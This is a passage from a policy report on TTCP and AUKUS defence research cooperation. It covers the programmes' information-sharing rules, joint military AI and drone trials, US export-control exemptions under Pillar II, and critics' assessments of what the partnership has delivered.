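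Next, Japan asks for the same material. As a third party, it would need Britain's permission for the earlier measurements and Canada's for the position records. The joint analysis would need written approval from all three countries that ran the trial. If they had already issued it as an ordinary TTCP report, New Zealand and the United States would also have to approve releasing it to Japan, although neither took part in the trial. Issuing the analysis as a TTCP report can therefore make it easier to share within TTCP but harder to share with anyone else.

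Originator control could complicate the trial before it begins. If the British measurements contained American information, Britain would need US consent to share them with its partners.

### Delays and administrative costs

Equipment transfers have their own procedure, which may also apply to software packages. TTCP estimates that the United States typically takes three to six months to process a transfer. When the United States is not involved, the other members can use a standard form. The handbook does not clearly distinguish software packages from software that scientists can exchange as ordinary information, so a team that expects to simply send software to its partners might first need a formal transfer agreement.

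A project arrangement usually takes 9 to 18 months to prepare and approve. If time is short, Principals other than the American one can authorise their deputies in Washington to sign for them, which may save several months. That timeline could be reasonable for a project lasting years, but a question about a newly discovered threat may need an answer sooner.

US law causes part of the delay. Baker (2014), in *International S&T Cooperation*, slides from the Pentagon's international technology office, calls the US process for research agreements "time consuming and documentation intensive". The military departments need authority to develop a project agreement and then final approval to conclude it. Defence lawyers and financial officials review the text, and Congress has 30 days to consider it. These steps apply to US defence research agreements in general, so TTCP could not remove them by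 changing its own rules.

Even work without a formal agreement involves some administration. Each group must report to the Principals every year, and its members have to arrange visits, security clearances and national approvals. To keep this work manageable, TTCP limits most business meetings to five working days and allows its leaders to appoint assistants.

### Evidence that the programme works

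TTCP has lasted almost 70 years and still attracts many researchers. In 2014 Baker counted 1,200 scientists and engineers from 170 organisations, working on 300 active strands of research. *DoD Represented at Five Eyes Technology Principals Meeting* (2023), a US defence news item republished by MilitarySpot, put the number at more than 2,000 people, and Dstl gives a similar figure. The programme may have grown, or officials may have changed whom they count.

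*The Technical Cooperation Program*, from Australia's defence science organisation, DSTG, describes the programme as the country's most important link to its partners' defence laboratories. Australia contributes to about 60 specialist areas and can extend its research at little cost. These are good reasons to remain a member, but they come from an organisation that helps run the programme.

Official accounts describe TTCP's results mostly in general terms. In the 2023 news item, Steven Wax, then the acting US assistant secretary of defence for science and technology, credited TTCP with bringing medical innovations to the battlefield, influencing the design of future equipment and helping military operations. Wax did not name the innovations or estimate their effect. The handbook is slightly more specific, citing 2005 trials on shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles as an example of rapid work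 with useful results for military operations.

TTCP also gives annual awards for outstanding research. Its groups nominate candidates, and the Principals choose the winners for excellence, relevance and productivity. The programme's website used to publish case studies, which TTCP (2004) described as particularly successful projects. Neither the awards nor the case studies show how a typical project performs.

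The groups also rate themselves green, yellow or red each year on the relevance and quality of their work, their ability to adapt, and their productivity. The guidance suggests counting reports, completed tasks and projects that other programmes have adopted, but warns against using the productivity rating to discourage difficult research. The executive chair and the group's assigned deputy, who are also responsible for helping the group succeed, settle the final ratings.

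The US instruction requires an annual evaluation of TTCP's effectiveness and resource needs. The Defense Department does not appear to publish these evaluations, and no independent review of the programme appears to be public. The 1972 cutback is some evidence that the members can recognise and end weak projects, although the members themselves judged which projects were weak.

In the absence of an outside review, TTCP's long life is probably the best evidence in its favour. Its five member governments have repeatedly decided that the benefits justify the cost and the risk of leaks, even though they can decline individual activities. But a government might also stay for diplomatic reasons, and the programme's survival does not show how much of the research would have happened without it.

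Most of the programme's recent work is not public. New Zealand Defence Force's *OIA 2024 5206 Defence Science and Technology MOU meeting reports* (2024) is a rare internal account of a Principals' meeting, which New Zealand released under its freedom of information law with parts withheld, including an entry in the list of enclosures. Public sources contain no figures on how often members refuse each other's requests, how long an ordinary exchange takes, or how many leaks have occurred. Outsiders can therefore describe TTCP's rules in detail but cannot measure how well they work in practice.

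## Joint AI and autonomy trials under TTCP and AUKUS

Since 2018, the countries in TTCP and AUKUS have tested AI and autonomous vehicles together in military trials. They have combined their software in one control system, flown drones with models that an ally helped to train, and attacked an ally's robots to find weaknesses. The trials show that allied governments can exchange working AI systems as well as reports about them. How well the systems worked is less clear, because the governments have published few results.

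| Trial | Date and place | Countries | What they exchanged | Published performance results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy Strategic Challenge (TTCP) | November 2018, Jervis Bay, Australia | All five TTCP members | Software components and control of vehicles | Completion rates, response times and users' ratings |
| UK–US laboratory trials | 2021 and 2022, both countries | UK, US | Data, algorithms and trained models | None |
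| Upavon trial (AUKUS) | April 2023, England | Australia, UK, US | Trained models | None |
| AI Strategic Challenge (TTCP) | 2023, Jervis Bay, Australia | All five TTCP members | Mostly unstated | One experiment that was probably part of it |
| TORVICE (AUKUS) | Late 2023, South Australia | Australia, UK, US | Access to vehicles for an ally to attack | None |
| RAAIT at Project Convergence (AUKUS) | Early 2024, California | Australia, UK, US | Data, models, algorithms and control of drones | A time for adapting the AI |
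| Army Warfighting Experiment (AUKUS) | March 2026, England | Australia, UK, US | Mission data, training images and models | None |

### One operator and 17 vehicles

In November 2018, more than 100 scientists from the five TTCP countries met at HMAS Creswell, a naval base in south-eastern Australia, for the Autonomy Strategic Challenge. It was the scientific part of a larger event that also included an industry exhibition and exercises with equipment already in service, according to SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019). The scientists wanted to know whether one person could direct many uncrewed vehicles of different kinds. At the time, each vehicle tended to need at least one operator and its own control station, according to the UK government's *Dstl participates in the latest unmanned systems military exercise*.

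*Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of any of these trials. Fourteen organisations from all five countries supplied 22 components, which the team joined into a control system called AIM. One British component, COMPACT, managed the policies that let autonomous vehicles operate safely near crewed ones. With AIM, one operator managed 17 vehicles at once. Six were real, including aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, and the rest were simulated.

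The team evaluated AIM in six live trials and seven simulated ones. In the live trials, an experienced operator dealt with smugglers, protected a military unit and responded to an attack on a base, while seven specialists from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States watched and rated the system. In the simulated trials, each an hour long with 35 tasks, the specialists took the controls themselves.

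On average, the missions were more than 92% complete. Operators took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer a commander's question, although answer times varied widely. More than 95% of the answers were correct. Operators kept their workload acceptable partly by dropping less important tasks. Six of the seven specialists thought the approach had great value for future operations, but their trust in the system varied. The team suggested that the system was immature or that the specialists did not fully understand it.

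Pongracic and colleagues do not compare AIM with ordinary control stations, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also list weapon accuracy and violations of COMPACT's policies among their measures, but give no results for either. Even so, an ally that took no part in the trial could learn from their account what the system did well and where users had doubts.

### The AI Strategic Challenge and a contest between robot boats

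TTCP returned to HMAS Creswell in 2023 for its AI Strategic Challenge. DSTG's *AI technology rises to the challenge* (2024) reports that more than 150 defence scientists took part, again from all five countries. It names four of the five experimental streams: recognising objects with computers in the field, sharing military resources between systems, helping soldiers on foot understand their surroundings, and adversarial AI, which concerns attempts to fool or disrupt an AI system.

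Chris Shanahan, who directed the experiments, said they were meant to put AI "under stress" in realistic conditions and reveal its strengths and weaknesses. DSTG's account does not describe any of the weaknesses the scientists found.

One result probably did become public. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes contests between robot boats on a stretch of coast in October 2023. These contests were probably part of the challenge, because a photograph in DSTG's article shows two of the paper's authors there with boats from the same manufacturer as those in the paper.

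Each side had two boats. A boat scored one point for reaching the opponents' flag and two more for carrying it home. Defenders could stop an attacking boat by tagging it. Some teams used rules written by people, such as turning back to defend whenever an opponent entered their zone. Others used deep reinforcement learning, in which software learned by trial and error as it played the game in a simulator. The teams with written rules did better.

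The researchers discussed the contests mostly in qualitative terms and expected the gap to narrow as learning methods improved. Still, this is a rare published case in which machine learning, the more fashionable approach, lost. The result may have been easy to publish because the boats were playing a game and used open-source software, so it revealed little about any weapon.

### The British and American forerunner

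The AUKUS trials built on a December 2020 agreement between Britain's Dstl and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) to develop and share AI for military use, made nine months before AUKUS was announced. Ripple's *U.S. and UK research labs collaborate on Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the laboratories' first demonstration, in October 2021. It brought together 15 machine-learning algorithms, 12 British and American datasets, and five automated workflows for training models. The scenario was a simulated battle in which British and American brigades fought side by side.

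The laboratories moved to field trials a year later, in November 2022, when a joint team of 30 specialists took their shared AI tools to a US Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California. Four weeks later, some of them put the algorithms on a swarm of British drones on Salisbury Plain in England. They retrained a model at the ground station and updated it while the drones were flying, according to the UK government's *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations*.

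### How one country's data can train another's drone

The laboratories were building a shared pipeline, a series of steps for turning raw data into a working model. For example, Australia might have aerial images of an armoured vehicle that British drones have never photographed. Australian staff would label the vehicle in each image, using a list of vehicle types that both countries had agreed on. Engineers would add the images to a shared dataset, train a model, and test it on other images kept out of training. They would then convert the model into a format that the British drone's computer could run.

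British operators correct the model's mistakes during flights, and these corrections go into the next round of training. Britain can now recognise the vehicle without having collected the original images, and Australia gets a model trained on corrections from British flights.

The exchange can fail if the two countries' conditions differ too much. A model trained on clear views of a vehicle in open desert may miss the same vehicle under trees, or when a different camera films it from higher up. Britain therefore has to know how Australia tested the model before relying on the score.

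If Australia reports that the model finds 90% of vehicles, Britain will want to know how difficult the images were and how many false alarms the model raised. A more sensitive model usually finds more vehicles but also raises more false alarms, so two countries that test the same model at different settings will get different scores. Agreed test methods prevent this. The countries also have to repeat the tests after retraining, because a model that learns new targets can get worse at recognising old ones.

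Dstl and AFRL used "model cards" to pass on what an algorithm does well and badly, so that a commander can choose an algorithm for a mission and understand the risk of using it for anything else. A card is in effect a short evaluation finding that accompanies the model. The agreement also included joint research on how to test and verify AI.

Originator control is harder to apply to a jointly trained model than to a report. A country can identify its own paragraphs in a report and ask its allies not to pass the report on, but engineers cannot easily remove the influence of one country's images from a trained model. The model may also reveal which vehicles that country wanted to find. The partners would do best to agree before training who may keep and reuse the model. Officials do not say in their public accounts of the AUKUS trials whether the partners did this.

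### Upavon, April 2023

AUKUS held its first AI and autonomy trial on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield on the edge of Salisbury Plain. Dstl organised it, and more than 70 military, civilian and industry staff took part, according to Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* (2023). EX2's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* lists the Australian Army, DSTG and AFRL among the participants, along with the Australian branches of Boeing and the drone maker Insitu.

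The three countries used drones and ground vehicles as a swarm to detect and track military targets. Joint teams developed and tested the models and operated the drones, which included the British Ghost and the Australian CT220. The teams added new targets to the models, retrained the models during flight and exchanged them between the countries' drones.

The Australian Department of Defence (2023) called the retraining and exchange "world firsts". The US Department of War's (then the Defense Department's) *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* calls them firsts only for the three countries together. The American wording is safer, since Dstl and AFRL had updated a model in flight a few months earlier. Neither announcement gives detection rates or false alarms, so it is unclear whether retraining made the models more accurate.

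### Attacks on an ally's vehicles

In late 2023 the AUKUS countries met in South Australia for a trial called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE). Britain and the United States brought robotic ground vehicles, some standing in for missile launchers, though none carried weapons. Australian scientists then attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers and interfered with their positioning and timing systems, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). The partners wanted to see whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to their network.

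TORVICE is the trial that most resembles frontier AI evaluation, especially tests in which evaluators try to defeat a model's safeguards. Britain and the United States allowed an ally to look for flaws in systems they might use in war. Australia presumably learned which attacks worked, which is some of the most sensitive information a test can produce. It could learn this because the three governments had agreed to the attacks and would all benefit from stronger vehicles.

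The partners had already tried something similar at the April 2023 trial. Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon official in charge of trusted AI and autonomy, said they had carried out "rigorous red teaming" there, meaning attacks by friendly testers.

The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* reports that the vehicles completed or attempted "a large number of missions" under attack, but not how many succeeded. The governments did not publish an overall success rate, although it would help an enemy less than a list of successful attacks would.

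### Adapting in under ten hours

The next AUKUS trials were part of the Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT) series. They took place during Project Convergence, a large US Army experiment that Janes dates to February and March 2024. *AUKUS Pillar II milestones hint at future integrated autonomous, artificial intelligence operations*, a US military video (Oliver, 2024), gives the location as Camp Pendleton in California.

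Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* describes one of the missions. A British RedKite drone searched for opposing forces, using software that adjusted to the data it collected. A second drone took detailed images to confirm what the RedKite had found. The information went to a command post, where a uniformed "AI officer" checked it before an Australian XT-8 drone carried out a simulated strike. Meanwhile, a joint team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft.

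The American and Australian accounts make clear that the drones' strikes were simulated. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* could easily be read as meaning that the drones fired on real targets, because it describes them as letting an operator "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground".

Sablon said that each country had previously trained its own models on its own data for its own aircraft, but that the three could now use any combination of datasets, models, algorithms and vehicles. Sablon added that the United States benefited because its systems no longer learned only from American operational data (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). Even the largest partner can therefore gain from an exchange, although Sablon did not say how much the allied data had improved the models.

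Sablon also called it a huge milestone to be able to collect data, train and test AI, and adapt to unexpected threats "in less than 10-hours at the edge", meaning on computers in the field, close to the troops and drones. It is not clear whether the team completed this whole cycle during the trial, or how many times. In the same statement, Sablon said the partners still hoped to reach an interchangeable and robust pipeline. Sablon did not say how accurate the models were after ten hours or what the testing involved.

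The ten hours covered technical work by people who already had permission to share, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 9 to 18 months that a TTCP project arrangement usually takes. Officials have not published how long it took to get that permission, which would be more relevant to a government waiting for an evaluation finding.

### Drone swarms on Salisbury Plain

In March 2026 the three armies took AUKUS drones to the Army Warfighting Experiment, a British event for testing new military technology. They spent two weeks preparing near Copehill Down on Salisbury Plain and a third taking turns flying missions to see how well their systems shared data, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026).

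British drones sent the information they collected to a British server, which immediately relayed it to American and Australian servers. Each government could use its own server to filter what its allies receive, although only automatic filters would be practical at that speed. The British Army does not mention any filters.

The countries also shared images for training the AI to distinguish friendly from enemy equipment. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards called supplying these images "a mammoth task". Before the drones flew, the three countries had to agree on what a swarm could do without a person's approval. Sharing a model therefore involved agreeing on how to use it as well as on file formats.

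Operators launched up to six drones at a time to search woodland, compared with two in earlier exercises. They checked the AI's identifications, and engineers used these checks to improve the models. The experiment ended with assessed missions that tested the operators and the limits of the technology, but the Australian Department of Defence (2026) does not report the scores.

Hing-Wah Kwok of DSTG said that the partners could retrain models in the field and exchange them quickly through common standards. Officials had announced much the same after the Upavon trial three years earlier. The partners may have since made the process more reliable or extended it to harder conditions, but outsiders cannot measure the progress without accuracy figures from both trials.

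### Control of vehicles and algorithms at sea

The AUKUS partners have also shared algorithms and sensor data in naval trials. The UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (December 2023) announced that British algorithms had processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. By July 2025 the partners were using jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A aircraft to search for submarines. The algorithms analysed data from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea. The Australian Department of Defence states that the algorithms could find submarines faster than human operators alone, but gives no times or error rates.

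The partners have also given each other control of vehicles. In October 2024, staff in the United States operated autonomous systems near Jervis Bay, while staff at Jervis Bay operated others off the US coast. In late 2025, more than 200 people tested about 30 new technologies on Australia's east coast. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) set out plans for a shared approach to the software that commands these vehicles. In October 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reported a demonstration with both crewed and autonomous systems.

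Non-members can sometimes join a single activity. In July 2025, Japan worked with the AUKUS partners on using sound signals to give tasks to a large underwater vehicle. It did so without joining AUKUS or gaining access to its other trials.

### Limits of the public evidence

Nearly all of this information comes from the ministries and laboratories that ran the trials. Press coverage adds little independent evidence, since much of it repeats official announcements. Defence Leaders' *AUKUS Partners Hail Progress On AI And Autonomous Systems* (2024), for example, is an abridged US press release. Officials quoted in such announcements have good reason to emphasise success, especially when a programme needs continued funding from three governments.

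The evidence that exchanges took place is fairly strong. All three governments describe them, often naming the drones, the laboratories and the people in charge. There is much less evidence that the exchanged models were accurate, that they outperformed national ones, or that armed forces later used them. The announcements include almost no error rates, failed missions or abandoned experiments, although trials that test technology to its limits must have produced some.

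Security is part of the reason so little has been published, but the 2018 results show that governments can release average scores and users' doubts without revealing how to defeat a system. The partners probably hold much fuller results among themselves. If so, the trials may have worked well for sharing findings between governments, while leaving the public and other allies with little to check.

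### Differences from frontier models

The AI in these trials mostly did narrow jobs, such as finding vehicles in images or steering a boat, so testers could decide in advance what counted as success. A frontier model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other programs, so no test covers everything it might do. Its scores also depend heavily on how testers elicit its abilities, so two allies would have to agree on many more details before comparing scores.

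Governments also controlled most of the AI they exchanged. Companies supplied drones and some of the software, but worked for the ministries. The partners could copy a model, retrain it on an ally's images and load it onto another country's aircraft. Unless a frontier model's weights are freely available, a government testing it usually needs the company's permission to do any of this and depends on the company to correct any flaws.

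The partners' joint testing and the model cards that Dstl and AFRL developed are therefore the most useful examples for frontier models, since neither requires a government to own the model. Civil AI institutes have gone further with commercial models by running their own joint tests.

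## AUKUS Pillar II: export-control reform and record of delivery

Engineers in the AUKUS trials could exchange models within hours only after their governments allowed them to share the technology. One obstacle was American export law, which requires permission to send military technology even to close allies. Since 2023 the three governments have changed their laws so that companies need far fewer permissions. Companies are using the new rules, but Pillar II has so far produced many more trials than new equipment for the armed forces.

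### How Pillar II works

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021, with submarines for Australia as Pillar I. The Australian Department of Defence lists six technology areas for Pillar II: quantum, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, hypersonics, and autonomy and AI. The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) counts eight because the partners' original list also included innovation and information sharing.

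TTCP stops at research and demonstrations. Pillar II is supposed to supply the armed forces with technology they can use, so it depends much more on companies, and therefore on export law.

David Nockels, who leads Pillar II in Australia's defence department, explained at the June 2026 *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* that Australia pays for Pillar II from its ordinary defence investment budget and buys through its usual contracts. He said this was deliberate, because many innovation programmes have struggled when run separately from the people who would use the results. Because Australia uses its usual contracts, few carry an AUKUS label, and outsiders find it hard to trace what Pillar II has paid for.

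The partners also run joint competitions for companies through their national innovation agencies. The 2025 competition, on undersea communications and the control of autonomous systems, drew more than 275 entries. Three Australian companies won contracts worth over $6 million in total, and Britain divided £3 million among three British suppliers and an American one. These sums are small for defence. They can fund the development and demonstration of a technology, but not its supply to a navy.

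### Why close allies still needed licences

The main American rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. They apply to everything on the US Munitions List, including "technical data", such as the information needed to design, build or test a weapon. Before the reforms, an American supplier would normally have needed a licence to email technical data on a sensor to a British drone maker. The British company would then have needed further American approval to pass the data to an Australian partner.

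Advice can also need approval. One commenter on the new rules described an Australian defence department that hires an American company to advise it on a classified electronic system. The company has to read classified information supplied by Australia, but sends Australia no American hardware, software or technical data. In its final rule of December 2025, the State Department confirmed that the company would need a licence or similar approval if the advice itself was classified. It added that advice does not become classified merely because the adviser has read classified material. The State Department wants to control how Americans use their expertise abroad, even when no American technology leaves the United States.

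Decades of alliance had produced some narrow exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) describes trade treaties with Britain and Australia that took effect in 2012 and 2013. The treaties removed the licence requirement for some commercial exports to approved users, but they set their own rules on recipients, markings and records, and US law limited which items they could cover. Section 126.4 of the ITAR also exempts transfers under a government agreement to develop or produce arms together.

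Canada has had a broader exemption for unclassified items. In 1999 the United States cut it back after discovering unauthorised exports of American equipment through Canada. Canada tightened its own controls, and in 2001 the United States expanded the exemption again. Under AUKUS, allies also got easier access to American technology by adopting controls closer to the American ones.

### The exemption for AUKUS partners

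Congress authorised a new exemption in the annual defence law of December 2023, but the administration first had to certify that each ally's export controls were comparable to those of the United States. In April 2024 the State Department updated Congress on its progress but did not certify either country, as Harris (2024) reported in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* The administration certified both countries in August, and the exemption took effect almost three years after AUKUS was announced.

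| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Congress authorises the exemption, and faster licensing for Australia, Britain and Canada |
| April 2024 | The US Commerce Department drops many licence requirements for dual-use exports to Australia and Britain |
| August 2024 | The State Department certifies both allies' export controls |
| September 2024 | The US exemption and a matching British general licence take effect |
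| March 2025 | New offences under Australia's amended export law take effect |
| December 2025 | Congress ends its advance review of large exports under the exemption, and the State Department issues its final rule |
| February 2026 | American and Australian officials exchange letters encouraging companies to use the exemptions |
| May 2026 | The three defence ministers promise to shorten the list of excluded technologies |

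The exemption, section 126.7 of the ITAR, lets companies and governments send military equipment, technical data and services between the three countries without a licence if they meet several conditions. The transfer must be to or within the territory of one of the three countries, and the item must not be on the Excluded Technology List. There are also limits on value and on manufacturing major military equipment abroad.

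Everyone who takes part must be eligible. American companies qualify by registering with the State Department. British and Australian companies apply through their own governments to become "authorised users", and the State Department also vets them. Anyone with access to the item, which can include a freight company, must qualify. Technical data can be stored on a server in any of the three countries, but the people who receive it must still qualify.

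Since December 2025, national government departments in Britain and Australia have qualified without having to appear on the list of authorised users. This should include UK AISI, so an American company could send it technical data on a military AI system without an export licence if the data met the other conditions.

The United States keeps control over exempted American data after it is transferred. If an Australian company uses the data to build a product, that product also falls under the American rules. The company can transfer it to other eligible users in the three countries, but needs State Department authorisation to send it elsewhere. This resembles originator control, except that it also covers what the recipient makes with the information.

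Two commenters opposed the exemption outright because they feared it would lead to insecure trade in weapons. The State Department replied that the exemption's conditions and the countries' shared security standards would keep the trade secure. Some companies complained instead that enrolment was slow and burdensome.

The final rule also added a separate exemption for contractors who support the three countries' armed forces on deployment. But it kept the original exemption's value limits, which the State Department said the law required. Congress had removed the related notification requirement earlier that month, and the rule seems not to have reflected that change.

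#### What Australia and Britain changed

Britain issued a general licence that lets companies export most defence goods and technology to Australia and the United States without individual applications. Australia created exemptions but also tightened its law, adding new offences from 1 March 2025. *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026), a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes both countries' changes.

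The United States Studies Centre has pointed out that the reforms relied on Britain and Australia copying American controls. Both countries can now trade more easily with their most important defence partner, but the stricter rules could make it harder to work with other countries. A government that wanted this kind of access to American AI findings might have to accept a similar trade-off.

### The excluded technologies and AI

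The American exclusion list appears in the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). It excludes some technologies because a statute requires it and others because officials want to keep reviewing each export. The entries include cluster munitions, nuclear weapons technology, classified encryption equipment and many missile parts.

Exporters have to work out for themselves whether an item is on the list. In a State Department example, an exporter checking one radio part has to look at five entries, one of which excludes the part if it belongs to certain classified radios. Britain and Australia have their own lists, which do not exactly match the American one.

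No entry on the American list mentions AI. In 2024 the State Department also made autonomous systems easier to share by dropping a proposed exclusion for source code, exempting drone flight-control systems from the missile entry, and ending the blanket exclusion of manufacturing know-how for classified uncrewed vessels. Much of the software for military drones can therefore probably be transferred without a licence.

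AI can still fall under an entry for something else. For example, a model that helps a classified intelligence system analyse signals might count as part of that system. The list also has a catch-all entry for military items that fit no other category. These items are ineligible unless the State Department decides otherwise, and a new kind of military AI could initially be among them.

The list excludes technical data directly related to chemical and biological agents, which could cover evaluation questions whose answers explain how to make a weapon. A score alone would be much less likely to count as technical data, so separating the conclusion from the questions could help with export law as well as with disclosure.

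Most commercial AI models are not on the Munitions List and are more likely to fall under the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses. The department eased these rules for Australia and Britain in April 2024, but the US government still restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### How much companies use the exemption

By December 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users. In June 2026 Nockels said that about 620 Australian organisations had registered. They had notified the government of nearly 2,500 planned transfers, and licence-free exports from Australia to the other two countries had passed $460 million, presumably in Australian dollars.

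These figures are good evidence that Australian exporters use the system, but they do not measure the flow from the United States to its allies, which matters most for frontier AI. They also do not show how many of the exports would have gone ahead with a licence anyway.

The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain against the exclusion list. About 18% concerned items that the list barred from the exemption. The department processed these in 16.6 days on average, within the legal targets of 30 days for exports related to government agreements and 45 days for others. But each request counts equally toward the percentage, whether it concerns a minor part or the central technology of a joint project.

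The other 82% of requests were not on the exclusion list. Some may have failed a different condition, but companies may have made others out of habit or caution. Officials seem to have been concerned about this, because the letters of February 2026 encouraged companies to use exemptions instead of "defaulting to licence applications", according to *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), a joint American and Australian factsheet. The letters did not change the law, and a company that wrongly claims an exemption can face penalties, so it may prefer the certainty of a licence it does not need.

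### Barriers outside export law

An exemption from licensing does not by itself allow an ally to see classified information. American companies can send classified items under section 126.7, but they must still follow the rules for protecting them. The disclosure process described earlier also applies, and a NOFORN marking still bars release. Two commenters asked the State Department to make the Pentagon speed up its disclosure reviews for AUKUS. The department replied that this was beyond the scope of its rule and passed the suggestion to the Pentagon.

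The reforms did ease one rule about people. British and Australian citizens who also hold another nationality can now receive classified items without a separate licence if they have a clearance equivalent to Secret or above and meet the other conditions. In February 2026 British and Australian ministers named security clearances, moving staff between countries and cyber security standards as continuing barriers. The House of Commons Defence Committee has proposed a special AUKUS visa to help staff move.

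Approving computer networks is also still a problem. Each country has its own process for approving networks that hold sensitive defence information, so a company that meets one government's standards may still need another's approval. Until approved systems can connect, two organisations may have legal permission to share a file but no approved way to send it. Nockels called cyber security one of the more pressing barriers identified by companies and officials. The partners planned to agree on practical proposals for approving systems by the end of 2026.

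The exemption also excludes government-to-government sales. In 2023 a senior State Department official testified that the "vast majority" of American defence trade with Australia took this route. In January 2026 the department told the Congressional Research Service it was not changing the process for these sales to Australia and Britain. The reforms have therefore done most for companies that trade directly with each other.

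### The first signature project

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", to develop equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles. The vehicles will carry interchangeable payloads, such as sensors and weapons, for tasks that include protecting seabed cables and hunting submarines. Britain has promised £150 million, and the partners expect the first deliveries in 2027.

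In the first phase, each country will develop payloads for a different purpose through its own national programme and offer them to the others to buy. Joint development and production will come later. Australia plans to start with payloads it was already considering for its own forces. This makes the 2027 date more realistic, but the first deliveries will be weak evidence of what cooperation can achieve, since Australia might have bought similar equipment without AUKUS.

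The exclusion list could also restrict the project. It still bars design, engineering and manufacturing know-how for parts used only in classified payloads, and for classified ways of making undersea vehicles harder to detect. One commenter had warned that this entry would disrupt AUKUS work, but the State Department kept it in December 2025, saying these technologies needed continued review through licences or the older exemption for government agreements.

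Five months later, in a joint statement from the US Department of War, the ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to shorten the list. Pillar II's first major project depends on technology that its main legal reform left out. Squire Patton Boggs warned that, without changes, the most sensitive work on the payloads might need ordinary licences. Governments could avoid some of this licensing by using the older exemption.

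Australia also wants Congress to loosen the rules on missile technology in the defence law for 2027, and Nockels has met congressional staff to argue for this. Any such change would need to fit the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international arrangement to limit the spread of missiles, so the three AUKUS governments cannot remove every entry they might want to.

### Critics and the governments' reply

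Much of the criticism of Pillar II concerns a lack of focus. In an August 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Charles Edel and Abraham Denmark, who had helped to set up AUKUS as a US official, called Pillar II's priorities "too broad and unfocused", according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* (2025), which also warned that the risk of failure was growing. In January 2026 the United States Studies Centre reported similar complaints, including that Pillar II was a "solution in search of a problem", but thought the programme was making progress.

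The UK House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026), published in April, found the reasons for AUKUS sound but warned that stalled progress on Pillar II threatened delivery. It blamed weak political leadership, among other problems, and called for the prime minister to take a larger role. Evidence at a committee hearing in 2025 included a complaint that the government had moved leadership of AUKUS from the Cabinet Office, which works across departments, back to the defence ministry. This could matter for export rules, visas and clearances, since a defence ministry cannot change all of these alone.

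The Pentagon reached a more favourable conclusion, endorsing AUKUS in December 2025 after a five-month review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Endorses Aukus Security Pact After Five-Month Review*. The review was meant to identify ways to strengthen the pact, and the Pentagon did not publish it at the time, so the endorsement is better evidence of political support than of results.

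Governments have partly accepted the criticism. When John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, announced the signature project, he said that AUKUS had "talked too much and delivered too little" but that this had changed. Nockels, however, said that the claim that Pillar II had delivered nothing "could not be further from the truth", and that much of the work was classified.

Nockels then listed what he could discuss publicly. Besides the AI trials, the partners had flown hypersonic test vehicles, compared quantum clocks under different conditions, and used undersea vehicles to monitor important infrastructure. Operators in Australia had also controlled a large British undersea vehicle in UK waters. These are substantial technical achievements, but most are tests or demonstrations. The partners may already have equipment in service that they are keeping secret, but the public has no way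 to check.

*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, a December 2026 policy brief by Bryce Barros for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that a successful experiment does not by itself give the armed forces a new capability. Barros proposes that the partners start with a shared military problem, check whether existing equipment or better coordination could solve it, and then use experiments to fill the remaining gaps. He would measure the programme's success by performance against agreed requirements and by the time between agreeing on a need and first putting a solution into service.

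By that standard, Pillar II has little to show in public. If the payloads arrive in 2027, they will come about six years after AUKUS was announced, although the signature project will have taken only about a year. Edel's September 2026 assessment of the whole partnership, *AUKUS Turns Five*, was more positive than the August 2025 report. He credited AUKUS with building the "scaffolding" for deterrence but thought it still had to prove that the scaffolding could bear weight. The export reforms fit that description because they make cooperation easier but don't guarantee that the partners will produce anything.

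Barros's test is stricter than a test for sharing evaluation findings would need to be. A finding can help as soon as an ally reads it and changes a decision, whereas a weapon is useful only once it reaches the armed forces.

### Bringing in other countries

Japan and South Korea have held formal consultations about working with Pillar II, according to the University of Navarra's *Almost five years into AUKUS*. Japan took part in the July 2025 undersea trial but remained outside the export exemption, which Congress limited to Australia and Britain.

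Adding a partner can make sharing harder for the original three. If a Japanese company joins a transaction under section 126.7, the whole transaction loses the exemption and needs another form of approval. A licence application that includes a Japanese company also no longer qualifies for the faster process. The partners could keep the Japanese work separate, but that would be difficult if everyone needed the same technical data.

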